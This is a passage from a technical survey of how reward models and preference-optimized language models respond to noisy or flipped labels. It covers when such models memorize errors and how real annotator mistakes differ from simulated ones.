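Wu also swapped 30% of the labels according to margin instead of at random. The "easy" version swapped the pairs with the highest margins, and the "hard" version swapped those with the lowest. The hard swap nearly destroyed the signal in both architectures, while the easy swap left it largely intact. For DeBERTa, the hard swap changed 40% of test rankings, almost as many as training on pure noise (43.7%). The easy swap changed 23%, close to the 20.4% for random swaps.

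This is the reverse of what the Bradley-Terry gradients would suggest, which is that reversing the labels on the clearest 30% of pairs should do the most harm. Reversing a label changes the loss gradient with respect to that pair's margin by exactly 1, whatever the margin is. For a pair with a margin of 3, the gradient goes from 0.05 in one direction to 0.95 in the other, and for a tied pair it goes from 0.5 to 0.5 in the opposite direction. But the responses in a clear pair differ more along the shared pattern, so more of the change should reach the weights that all pairs share.

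Wu's explanation is that the model learns disproportionately from pairs in which the two responses are close in quality. That's true when the labels are right, but a reversed label on a pair with a clearly better response affects training more than any close pair does. The result needs repeating before anyone uses it to decide which pairs matter most. It does show that a model can tolerate 30% random errors and still fail when the same number of errors follow a rule.

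### Five epochs on HelpSteer2

A model trained for one epoch sees each pair only once, so it has little opportunity to memorize. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B for five epochs on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators rate each pair on seven levels, from −3 (the first response is much worse) to 3 (much better). The reward model learns cutoffs along with its scores, so it can predict the strength of a preference as well as its direction.

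In the harsher of their two noise tests, they replaced a share of the training labels with levels drawn at random. A random level points the wrong way only three times in seven, so the replacement rate overstates the noise. The table adds the share of labels that this procedure reverses, for pairs that were not ties:

| Labels redrawn | Labels reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
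| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

In the last row, as many labels are right as wrong and the rest are ties, so near-chance accuracy is expected. With 32% of labels reversed, the model kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing on RewardBench. Accuracy on safety pairs fell only slightly until half the labels were random, from 89.7% to 87.8%, while accuracy on reasoning pairs fell from 80.4% to 61.9%. Reasoning accuracy then rose to 72.4% with more noise, so single scores can easily be off by ten points.

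The milder test moved labels up or down by one level. Even with every label shifted, RewardBench accuracy was 84.6%, no worse than with clean data. But a one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it, so this result shows the effect of errors in preference strength and not the effect of flipped labels.

When all the labels were random, there was no shared preference pattern to learn, so any improvement on the training set would have been memorization. Afsharrad and colleagues report that performance on the training labels had barely improved after five epochs. Memorizing random labels from scratch therefore takes longer than five epochs, at least for this model and these settings.

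The model may still memorize some labels within five epochs. On the original HelpSteer2 labels, a variant of the same model predicted the exact level for 60.2% of the training pairs but only 29.7% of the test pairs, which suggests that it had fitted many training labels in ways that did not generalize. Perhaps memorization gets easier once a model has learned some real patterns, as Du and colleagues saw in their arithmetic models. If so, a run on purely random labels underestimates how fast a model memorizes errors mixed in with good data. The published curves don't separate redrawn labels from original ones, so they don't show whether this happened.

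### A third of the labels wrong, with known true scores

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) avoided unreliable test labels by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the ground truth. They trained smaller models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, for one epoch on up to 300,000 comparisons. In one version, they always labeled the response with the higher score as preferred. In the other, they drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability for the two scores, and 33.6% of the labels differed from those in the first version.

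Each trained model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. With accurate labels, the highest true score a model could reach this way grew in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. With noisy labels, the growth had the same shape but fit the formula less closely, which explained 95% of the variation instead of 99% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 96% instead of 99% for the larger one. These percentages don't measure how much the noise lowered the true score. But scores on new prompts kept improving as the noisy dataset grew, which would not happen if the models had mostly memorized their comparisons.

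The noise in this experiment does about as little harm as noise can at a 33.6% error rate, because the errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula and so fall mainly on close pairs. Flipping labels uniformly at the same rate would also reverse many clear preferences.

### A theory of short training on flipped labels

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that brief training can rank new examples correctly despite random flips. Their theorem is about direct preference optimization (DPO), in which developers skip the reward model and train the assistant itself on preference pairs, and about two related methods that use other losses. The assistant then has an implicit reward for each response:

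r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives response y to prompt x, π_ref is the same for the model before training, and β is a constant. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the margin between two implicit rewards.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Each response is a single token, and the same two tokens compete on every prompt. One is right for half the prompts and the other for the other half.
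- The model represents each prompt as a vector of fixed length, and the two kinds of prompt cluster around two different directions. A number γ measures how tight the clusters are.
- Each of the N labels is flipped independently with probability ε.
- Training is short enough that the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value.

The argument starts from the first gradient, which points along the difference between the average vectors of the two labeled groups. Random flips mix the groups. On average this shortens the difference by a factor of 1 − 2ε without turning it, so the model still moves in the right direction, only more slowly. What can turn it is sampling error, which shrinks as N grows. A lemma in the proof keeps the turn small as long as

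ε ≤ 1/2 − (3(2 + γ) / 2γ) · √(log N / N)

With γ = 1, this allows 22% of labels to be flipped for 2,000 examples and 46% for 160,000. The last step shows that the boundary between the two answers cannot rotate far from its initial position in the time allowed. The error rate on new prompts is therefore at most c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ))), where d is the number of dimensions and c is a constant. This bound is practically zero for tight clusters in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B.

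The theorem cannot show that memorization comes late, because it covers only the period before the boundary has moved enough to fit individual examples. It also gives no estimate of when that period ends in a real model. Pairs of long responses don't fall into two clear clusters either, especially when the two responses are close in quality.

Im and Li tested the prediction by training Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on statements that do or do not express a certain attitude, with 0% to 50% of the labels flipped. Accuracy held up to higher flip rates for willingness to make acausal trades, where the two clusters lay far apart, than for desire to remove safety precautions, where they lay closer together. Llama-3.2-3B separated the clusters less well on both topics and was less robust, while an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model separated them best and was the most robust. A model's resistance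 to flips thus depends partly on the features it has before preference training starts.

The factor 1 − 2ε also provides a simpler explanation for Wu's results, one that requires no assumption about the order of learning. If flips weaken the average signal by that factor and leave the sampling error about the same, N noisy pairs are roughly equivalent to N(1 − 2ε)² clean ones. With 30% flipped, HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs are equivalent to about 26,000 clean pairs. A reward model trained on 26,000 clean pairs might well be only a few points less accurate than one trained on 160,800.

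### When did the models fit the flipped pairs?

A reward model can finish training with good test accuracy in several ways. It may have learned the shared preferences and never fitted the flipped labels, or fitted them only late in training. It may also have memorized each flipped pair soon after seeing it, through features so specific to that pair that they didn't affect any test pair.

To tell these apart, a researcher would have to flip a known set of labels and record the margins of those pairs throughout training. No published study appears to have done this step by step for a reward model. Zhang, Jing and colleagues came fairly close in *Two Minds Better Than One*. They recorded each pair's average loss over several epochs and how much it varied, but they grouped the pairs by these measurements rather than by whether the label was known to be flipped.

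*On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks* (2023) reports this measurement for an image classifier, a small network learning to tell handwritten sevens from nines at a noise level of 40%. Early in training, its error fell on the correctly labeled images and rose on the mislabeled ones, as in the toy model. Liu and Lu got the opposite result in modular addition.

Testing a reward model requires one more control, a comparison between flipped pairs it has trained on and comparable flipped pairs it has not. During the first epoch, the margin of a flipped pair that the model has not yet seen reflects only what it learned from other pairs, so the difference between the two groups measures memorization. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, made this kind of comparison for the original labels in two datasets of human preferences.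 They trained 25 reward models on overlapping subsets, with each pair included in the training data of 20 models and left out for the other five. For most pairs, the models that had trained on the pair ranked it as labeled more often than the models that had not. Repeating this with known flips, at several points during the first epoch and after it, would show directly whether reward models learn preferences before they memorize errors.

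## Are the preference pairs a model learns last the mislabeled ones?

In real preference data, nobody knows in advance which labels are wrong, so researchers find the pairs that a model learns last, or never learns, and try to work out why. If models learn shared preferences before errors, wrong labels should be concentrated among these late pairs. They do seem to be more common there, but many of the late pairs, and probably most, have correct labels.

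### A consistent order of learning

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained language models with DPO and tracked the margin between the implicit rewards of the two responses in each pair. They define a pair's learned step as the first training step after which this margin stays above a threshold δ:

learned step = min { s : margin at step t > δ for every t > s }

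They set δ to 0.4, where the model gives the recorded label a probability of about 60%. They measured the learned step only on held-out pairs, so it does not depend on when the model saw a pair in training.

Gao and colleagues followed 300 pairs from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model, through 40 training runs. They trained each of four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, once on each of ten subsets of the training data. The models learned the pairs anywhere from step 1 to step 948, in much the same order in every run. They conclude that some pairs are inherently harder than others.

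Wrong labels would also produce a consistent order. Each pair has the same label in all 40 runs, so a pair whose label contradicts the pattern in most other pairs will come late every time. The models never train on these 300 pairs, so the learned step cannot show when a model memorizes anything. A held-out pair with a random wrong label should never be learned, because its margin falls as the model improves. The end of the order therefore probably mixes pairs that crossed the threshold late with pairs that never stayed above it.

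Checking every pair after every training step takes a lot of compute, so for whole datasets Gao and colleagues used validation loss instead. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and computed its loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged the losses for each pair. For each of the four models, the average validation loss had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with the average learned step. This is not very surprising, because learned step measures how soon the held-out margin grows and validation loss measures how large that same margin ends up.

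*DA-DPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which takes both images and text. DPO had limited success fitting the hardest held-out pairs. The paper attributes this to the fine-grained understanding those pairs require.

### Flipping the hardest 40%

Training on hard pairs, those with a high validation loss, made the models worse. Gao and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on all the pairs in random order, on all the pairs sorted from easy to hard, or on only the easiest 50% or 60%. A separate reward model then compared their answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. The models did best without the hard pairs, and the order of the easy ones made little difference. On UltraFeedback, training on the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. The drop was smaller on Argilla-7k, a small dataset known for its quality, which suggests that wrong labels cause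 at least some of it.

To test this directly, Gao and colleagues sorted Argilla-7k by validation loss, flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs and trained Mistral-7B on the result. Flipping the labels did not repair the damage, as it should have if most of them had been wrong. Changing the learning rate did not help either, nor did mixing random pairs into each batch to soften the shift from easy pairs to hard ones. They conclude that label noise is not the main cause.

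Flipping the labels of the hardest pairs is a weak test of whether those pairs are mislabeled, because it also makes the correct labels wrong. It reduces the number of errors only if more than half of those labels were wrong. Suppose 20% of all labels in a dataset are wrong and sorting by validation loss puts all of them in the hardest 40% of pairs. Half of that group is then mislabeled, so flipping it leaves the number of errors unchanged. In a carefully curated dataset, the noise rate is probably below 20%, so the flip would have added errors even if the sorting had found every mislabeled pair. The result makes it unlikely that nearly all the hardest pairs are mislabeled, but a large minority of them could be.

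The paper's examples suggest such a mixture. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected response has a babyish voice, full of giggles and bounces. Three pairs near the 60% mark are correctly labeled but require arithmetic with a 15-digit number, a logical inference and a translation from Japanese into Filipino. Gao and colleagues judge two of the three hardest pairs to be mislabeled. One of these two asks whether a sentence about World Cup tickets follows from a short passage. The rejected response is "Yes." and the preferred one is an excited ramble that never answers the question, in much the same voice as the rejected responses in the easiest pairs. A model that has learned to score this voice low will rank the pair against its label, and can fit the label only by treating the pair as an exception.

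### Flipping fewer pairs

If wrong labels are concentrated at the very end of the order, flipping a smaller group should work better. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models, which ranked a quarter of the pairs in HH-RLHF opposite to their labels. They divided the dataset into ten equal groups by the models' average margin and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on either of the two lowest groups did worse than guessing on validation data, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. Flipping the labels in the two lowest groups improved the models trained on them.

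This test is partly circular. The two lowest groups consist of pairs whose labels contradict what the ten models learned from the whole dataset, so a model trained only on those pairs will learn to contradict the ten models. GPT-4 had cleaned the validation labels, but it mostly agreed with the ten models wherever their margins were large in either direction. Accuracy would therefore fall below 50% even if every label in the two lowest groups reflected a sincere minority preference.

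In a test that did not use validation labels, the *RLTHF* (2025) team flipped the labels that disagreed with a trained reward model's rankings. These made up 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. The team then trained models by DPO on the original and the flipped data and compared how often each beat the model they had started from. Flipping helped overall, and the team inferred that it had corrected more labels than it spoiled.

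Gao and colleagues tried a selective correction as well, and it helped much less. They flipped only those UltraFeedback labels that ArmoRM, an independently trained reward model, considered wrong. The alternative was their own method, Selective DPO, which trains on the easiest half of the pairs, from easy to hard. These are the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a set of test prompts, after a correction for response length:

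| Training method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| DPO after flipping labels ArmoRM considers wrong | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| Selective DPO | 27.1% | 24.9% |

This is better evidence that errors are not the main problem than the 40% flip is, because it leaves most correct labels alone. But it depends on how well ArmoRM finds the errors. Flipping a label also keeps the pair in the training set, where it may do harm for some other reason, while Selective DPO removes the pair.

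### Do larger models learn the late pairs?

Gao and colleagues' own explanation is that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on growing shares of Argilla-7k, starting with the easiest pairs, and fitted a parabola to the win rates. The best share was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

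If nearly all the pairs past the 64% mark were mislabeled, the largest model should not have improved by training on more of them, since a wrong label is wrong for a model of any size. But larger models may also tolerate errors better, as Im and Li found for models whose features separated the two answers more clearly. The 14-billion-parameter model could then have learned from the correct labels in a mixed group while the wrong ones did it little harm. Either way, the pairs between 64% and 81% include many correct labels. The remaining 19% could be errors, or pairs that only a still larger model could use. The exact shares are less certain, because they are the peaks of fitted curves for one family of models on one small dataset.

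A smaller experiment also suggests that validation loss doesn't mostly reflect wrong labels. Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs sorted by the validation loss of a 3-billion-parameter model, and it did slightly worse than when the pairs were sorted by its own validation loss. If the losses mostly reflected wrong labels, it should matter little which model's loss was used.

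There are other ways to deal with hard pairs besides removing them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports better results from switching to ordinary supervised training on such pairs, and *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects training pairs by their difficulty.

### Checking the labels on hard pairs

An alternative to flipping the labels of hard pairs is to have the pairs labeled again. *REAL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on HH-RLHF, with GPT-4 as the second annotator. It represented each response by the average of a language model's final hidden states and called a pair hard if its two responses had similar representations. GPT-4 labeled random samples of 200 pairs each from the harder half, the easier half and the whole dataset. It agreed with the original labels least often on the hard pairs and most often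 on the easy ones. Models trained by DPO on the easier half also did better than those trained on the harder half. With Llama-2-7B, they beat the starting model on 72% of harmlessness prompts, compared with 66% after training on the harder half.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to more frequent labeling errors, but similar responses are also more likely to split opinion, which would produce some extra disagreement even if no annotator made a mistake. The study also did not measure when a model learns these pairs. Models plausibly learn pairs of similar responses late, because the responses differ less in the features the model has learned to score, but a model can learn a pair late for other reasons, such as the pair requiring arithmetic.

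Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, address the question more directly by identifying likely errors in HH-RLHF and tracking what happened to them in training. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a conversation with its two responses and asked which one people had preferred, then asked again after showing it a similar conversation with the label filled in. They flagged a pair if such examples raised or lowered the model's probability for that pair's label by an unusual amount. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most and judged whether either label was reversed. Confirmed errors were 2.2 times as common among the flagged pairs as among random ones.

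During DPO training, the confirmed errors behaved much like the flipped pairs in the toy model. At step 100, 56.7% of them had gradients that opposed the direction the model was moving, compared with 37.0% of clean pairs. The model ranked 41% of the confirmed errors in the labeled order, compared with 71% of the clean pairs.

Mislabeled pairs are learned later than clean pairs on average, but the two groups overlap a lot. The model ranked 59% of confirmed errors and 29% of clean pairs against their labels. If these rates held for the whole dataset and 20% of its labels were wrong, only about a third of the pairs the model ranks against their labels would be errors. That share would reach half only if about 33% of all labels were wrong.

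The true share could be higher or lower. Song and colleagues chose their candidates partly because the labels were implausible to Qwen3.5-9B, and then trained the same model, so they had to some extent selected for slow learning. Errors that nobody flagged may be easier to learn. But some of the "clean" pairs probably have wrong labels too, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. Relying on a language model to identify the wrong labels is a further problem.

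### What reward models memorize

A pair that comes late on held-out data may or may not be one that the model memorizes when it trains on it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured memorization in image classifiers, using the definition

memorization of example i = P(model predicts its label | i in training data) − P(model predicts its label | i left out)

The score is near 0 if the model can predict the label from other examples, and near 1 if it gets the label right only after training on that example. Retraining without each example in turn would take millions of runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 to 4,000 networks on random subsets containing 70% of the data. They could then compare, for each image, the networks trained on it with the rest.

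The most memorized images were a mixture of mislabeled and atypical ones, and the atypical ones were useful. About 32% of ImageNet images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. A network can fail to distinguish a rare but correct example from a mislabeled one, since nothing else in the data supports either label.

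Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, training 400 language models for each dataset. Memorization was highest for documents of medium difficulty. It was low for the hardest documents, because even the models trained on them had not learned them. A wrong label can therefore have a low memorization score if the model has not yet fit it.

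Verhoeven and colleagues applied this measure to reward models. For each pair, they took the average probability of the recorded label in the 20 Llama-3.2-1B models that had trained on it and subtracted the average in the five that had not. They left out all of a user's pairs together so that a model could not learn that user's taste from the others. The PRISM dataset has about 57,900 pairs, in which people rated responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. The COMMUNITY dataset has 137,000 pairs, in which people picked the best of four responses from a single model. Each pair's score is rough because only five models had not seen the pair. They therefore looked for general patterns by training a small network to predict the scores from features of the pairs and measuring how much each feature contributed.

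In the toy model with 25% of labels flipped, a model that has learned only the shared pattern gives correct labels a probability of 75% and flipped ones 25%. If it then memorizes everything, both rise to 100%. A flipped pair then has a memorization score of 0.75 and a correct one 0.25, but there are three times as many correct pairs, so they account for half of the total memorization. Reward models could therefore learn preferences first and still memorize correct pairs, but the highest scores should belong to pairs whose labels contradict the shared pattern.

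Some of Verhoeven and colleagues' results fit this. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which language models had written the two responses. People liked some of the 21 models much more than others, and the reward models learned to recognize their styles and score them accordingly. The reward models then had to memorize the pairs in which the less popular model won. They also memorized pairs in which the user preferred a refusal to an answer that complied, or a short response to a long one. Some of these labels may be mistakes, but others are surely correct, since a refusal is sometimes the better answer.

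The results on clear preferences do not fit the idea that memorized pairs are the mislabeled ones. In both datasets, pairs with a large human margin, meaning a wide gap between how much people liked the two responses, tended to be highly memorized. In PRISM, reward models fitted the pairs they had trained on better when the gap between the user's ratings was wider. For pairs they had not trained on, the gap made little difference except at the extremes. Someone who rates one response 90 and the other 10 probably did not misclick, so much of this memorization was presumably of correct labels. Verhoeven and colleagues call it misallocated, arguing that a reward model should learn the obvious cases from general rules and save memorization for subtle or controversial ones.

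Both datasets have features that could exaggerate this effect. For PRISM, the training loss itself included the human margin, which earlier work had found to improve performance on clearly different responses and worsen it on similar ones. COMMUNITY has no ratings to include in the loss, so the team estimated the human margin from cases in which several users had judged the same responses. But if those users split evenly, half the labels on the same pair contradict the other half. No model can fit them all, so training fit has to be lower on such pairs than on those where everyone agreed.

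The conflict with Gao and colleagues is also smaller than it looks, because the two papers define "easy" differently. Gao and colleagues call a pair easy if a model ranks it correctly without having trained on it, while Verhoeven and colleagues call it easy if people saw a clear difference. In PRISM, these two measures were only weakly related over most of the range, so many pairs that were obvious to the user would count as hard by validation loss. Reward models may have memorized these pairs because they could not detect what made the preference so clear.

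Memorization also varied with how the data was collected. In COMMUNITY, it was unusually high for users with no more than a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The reward models never received this information and must have picked it up from the conversation text, although the researchers found no clear difference in these users' English or choice of topics. A smaller set of runs on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results, with slightly more memorization overall.

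These results don't show the order in which the models memorized pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues computed their scores after three epochs, but validation accuracy had peaked after the first and then fallen, from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. Errors could have made up a larger or smaller share of what the models memorized early on. The training loss is one clue to the timing. It dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, when the models began training again on pairs they had already seen. Gradual progress on shared preferences would not cause a sudden drop there, so the models must have started memorizing individual pairs during the first epoch, before accuracy on new pairs peaked.

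## Are real annotators' errors learned as late as simulated ones?

Most of the evidence that networks fit wrong labels late comes from experiments in which researchers flipped labels at random. When researchers instead kept real mistakes by people or labeling programs, networks often began to fit them much sooner. But the most careful comparisons are from word, image and product classification, and errors in preference data may behave differently.

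### Six sources of errors in the same sentences

Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NOISEBENCH*, studied named-entity recognition, the name-marking task on which Tänzer and colleagues had seen BERT ignore randomly permuted labels for several epochs. Merdjanovska and colleagues took 5,885 news sentences with carefully corrected labels and collected six other sets of labels for them:

- **Expert:** the original labels of the dataset, before later researchers corrected them.
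- **Crowd:** a majority vote among crowdworkers.
- **Crowd++:** the right label if any crowdworker gave it, and otherwise the majority vote.
- **Distant supervision:** automatic matches with names in knowledge bases such as Wikidata.
- **Weak supervision:** a majority vote among 16 automatic sources, such as lists of first names.
- **LLM:** labels from GPT-3.5.

They then simulated each set in two ways. The uniform version has about the same noise rate as the original set, with wrong labels drawn at random. The class-matched version also copies how often annotators mislabeled each type of name as each of the other types. If annotators marked 10% of organizations as places, the simulation marks a random 10% of organizations as places.

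The team fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on each version for ten epochs and tested it on clean text. The table gives F1 scores for finding the names. The model trained on clean labels scored 94.0.

| Source of labels | Noise rate | Real errors | Class-matched errors | Uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| Crowd++ | 15.3% | 86.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
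| Crowd | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 | 88.4 |
| Distant supervision | 31.3% | 70.8 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| Weak supervision | 40.4% | 65.9 | 63.1 | 91.7 |
| LLM | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 | 89.7 |

The average was 74.4 with real errors, 76.9 with class-matched errors and about 91 with uniform errors. Most of the gap between real and uniform errors therefore comes from the types of names that annotators confuse, and a smaller part comes from the particular names they get wrong. The class-matched sets had slightly higher noise rates than the real sets, so the comparison probably understates the effect of the particular names.

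Weak supervision is the exception. Its simulated errors do more harm than its real ones, possibly because real labeling rules get some names right every time, and the model can learn from those. The simulation spreads the same errors over all names of a given type, so if most of them get a wrong label, the model has no reliably labeled group to learn from.

Merdjanovska and colleagues extended training to 100 epochs to see when the model fitted the errors. After each epoch, they compared its predictions on the training sentences with the noisy labels it was learning from and with the correct labels, which it had never seen. With class-matched errors, the early predictions were closer to the correct labels and the model fitted the wrong ones only later, whereas with real errors the predictions were closer to the noisy labels from the first epoch on. By the end, the model fitted both kinds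 of noisy label almost perfectly.

This difference appeared for all six sources. Real errors also showed no delay in two German label sets or in a smaller pretrained model. A model trained from random weights on the Crowd++ labels also fitted the errors early, so pretraining is not the cause.

Much of what Merdjanovska and colleagues call immediate memorization is probably the model learning the annotators' habits rather than fitting each wrong label separately. The models' mistakes on new text suggest this. Missing names made up 62% of the errors in the Crowd labels and 55% of the errors the trained model made on the test set. Models trained on several of the noisy sets often marked organizations as places, but the model trained on clean labels did not.

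The curves also can't rule out a very short early phase, because the first measurement came after roughly 150 steps (about 4,900 training sentences in batches of 32). But such a phase would be of little use for early stopping here. When the team used the clean test set to pick the best epoch in each ten-epoch run, average F1 across all runs, including the one on clean labels, rose only from 77.2 to 77.8.

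### Human labels for CIFAR images

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had three crowdworkers relabel each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority vote was wrong 9% of the time. They also made a harder set by using a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one, which made 40% of the labels wrong. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, one worker labeled each image, and 40% of the labels were wrong. Some of these "errors" are defensible. For example, workers often chose "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish, when the official label was "flatfish".

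On CIFAR-10, human errors lowered accuracy more than class-matched synthetic errors did. With 9% of labels wrong, standard training reached 87.8% accuracy with human errors and 92.1% with synthetic ones. At 40% noise, the figures were 77.7% and 86.7%. On CIFAR-100, the difference was only about a point (55.5% with human errors and 56.7% with synthetic ones).

Wei and colleagues also plotted memorization during training at three noise rates on CIFAR-10. They counted an image as memorized once the network gave some class a probability above 95%, and tracked correctly and wrongly labeled images separately. The network memorized more easily with human labels than with synthetic ones. They think this is because people make mistakes on ambiguous or misleading images, so that the image partly predicts the error.

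They tested this by sorting the images of each true class into five groups of similar images, using a network trained on clean labels to measure similarity. Human errors differed between the groups far more than class-matched errors did. For example, annotators might often label deer in one group "horse" but rarely do so in another. On CIFAR-100, the test found that human errors depended on the group in only about half of the classes, which may be why human and synthetic errors did similar harm there.

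Another of their results suggests that networks still learn something useful before they fit human errors. Early-learning regularization, the method by Liu and colleagues that keeps later predictions close to earlier ones, raised accuracy from 77.7% to 83.6% on the set with 40% human errors, and from 85.0% to 91.5% on one of the sets with about 18%. It would probably not have helped this much if the early predictions had already followed the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, the method did slightly better with human errors than with synthetic ones.

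### When the input predicts the error

*Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) compares networks that trained on an image with networks that did not, because high confidence in a wrong label does not show whether a network memorized it. Both groups gave the wrong label a high probability for more of the human errors than the synthetic ones. For example, most images in one cluster of deer were labeled "horse", and networks predicted "horse" for a deer in that cluster even if they had never seen that image.

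Overall, though, a larger share of the synthetic errors had low memorization scores, perhaps because the networks had not fitted many of them.

The effect can be large in text. *AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab et al., 2024) collected about 502,000 product titles from the online marketplace Allegro. Users had listed 15% of the products in the wrong category, such as a ceiling dome under pendant lamps, and experts had supplied the right one. The team trained a classifier on the users' categories and measured the share of users' mistakes it repeated on held-out products. That share rose throughout training and reached up to 70%. It stayed near zero with uniform errors at the same rate, and was 2% to 8% with simulated confusions between similar categories. The classifier could not have memorized products it had never seen, so it must have learned a general pattern in the users' mistakes.

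Early-learning regularization did not help with these real errors. Accuracy was 63.7% with or without it. In some of the marketplace's categories, most labels are wrong. For example, safety shoes often appear under ankle boots. In such a category, a network that learns the majority pattern first will learn the error first, and keeping its predictions close to its early ones then preserves the error. By contrast, in the CIFAR-10 set with about 18% errors, most labels in each class are right.

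Which pattern a network learns also depends on which one it can represent easily. *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which the correct label of a photo was the position of a pink pixel, and the wrong label was the object in the photo. With half the labels wrong, a convolutional network, which is suited to recognizing objects, reached 68% accuracy. A simple fully connected network, which learns the pixel's position from far fewer examples, reached 90%. When the wrong labels were unrelated to the photo's content, the two networks did about equally well (74.5% and 75.0%).

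Li, Zhang and colleagues trained these networks until they fitted nearly all the labels, so the experiment compares final results, not the order of learning. Still, it suggests that a reward model could learn errors early if they follow an easier pattern than the correct labels do. For example, annotators may often choose a worse answer for its confident tone, which a pretrained language model detects more easily than a subtle mistake.

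The harm an error does is separate from how soon a network fits it. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) replaced up to 80% of the images in two datasets with wrongly labeled images from web searches. These did much less harm than uniform label flips. With the web images, accuracy also fell less from its peak by the end of training, and on a dataset of car models it hardly fell at all. Jiang and colleagues suggest that networks may not learn patterns first on such data. But the mislabeled web images often resembled correctly labeled ones, so fitting them may have done little harm whether it happened early or late.

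*NoisywikiHow* (2023) also reports flatter accuracy curves under what it calls real-world noise than under synthetic noise. But Merdjanovska and colleagues say the "real-world" noise was also simulated, to imitate human errors.

### Close pairs are a different case

In preference data, errors probably concentrate on pairs whose responses are close in quality. *RLTHF*, for example, reports that human errors in HH-RLHF and TL;DR are mixed in with the pairs that are hard to annotate. Ambiguous images in CIFAR-10 are similarly hard to label, but they draw annotators toward one particular wrong answer, as when a deer looks like a horse. Closeness in quality makes errors more likely without favoring the worse response, so at least half of the labels on close pairs should still be right.

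If annotators make errors only because two responses are close in quality, those errors give a reward model no wrong rule to learn. The model could learn one only if some other feature, such as length or tone, drew annotators to the worse response. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) builds a version of DPO that assumes the chance of a flipped label depends on the content of the pair, which could cover both kinds of error. The two kinds have to be considered separately when asking how late errors are learned.

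Even without a rule, a model should memorize errors on close pairs sooner. In the toy model with one shared weight and a private weight for each pair, suppose the shared pattern puts the margin of a wrongly labeled pair at −d. The time the private weight needs to bring that margin up to zero is

t = n × (d + 1 − e^(−d))

With 10,000 pairs, this is about 39,500 time units for a clear preference with d = 3, but only 3,800 for a close one with d = 0.2. Both are far longer than the roughly 23 units the shared weight took to settle, so the order of learning stays the same. But errors on close pairs are harder to spot, since the margins of correct and wrong labels start just 0.4 apart when d = 0.2.

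### Evidence from reward models

Researchers have measured how much different kinds of error harm reward models, but no published study appears to have compared when a reward model fits human errors with when it fits matched random flips.

Li and colleagues trained reward models for simulated robots on preferences with 10% to 40% of labels flipped. They compared uniform flips with eight kinds that depended on the pair being compared, and measured how well a robot performed after training on the learned reward. They used RIME, a method that filters out labels that disagree strongly with the reward model's predictions. Across three tasks, flips that depended on the pair led to worse performance than uniform flips in 83% of comparisons at the 10% noise rate, 46% at 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%.

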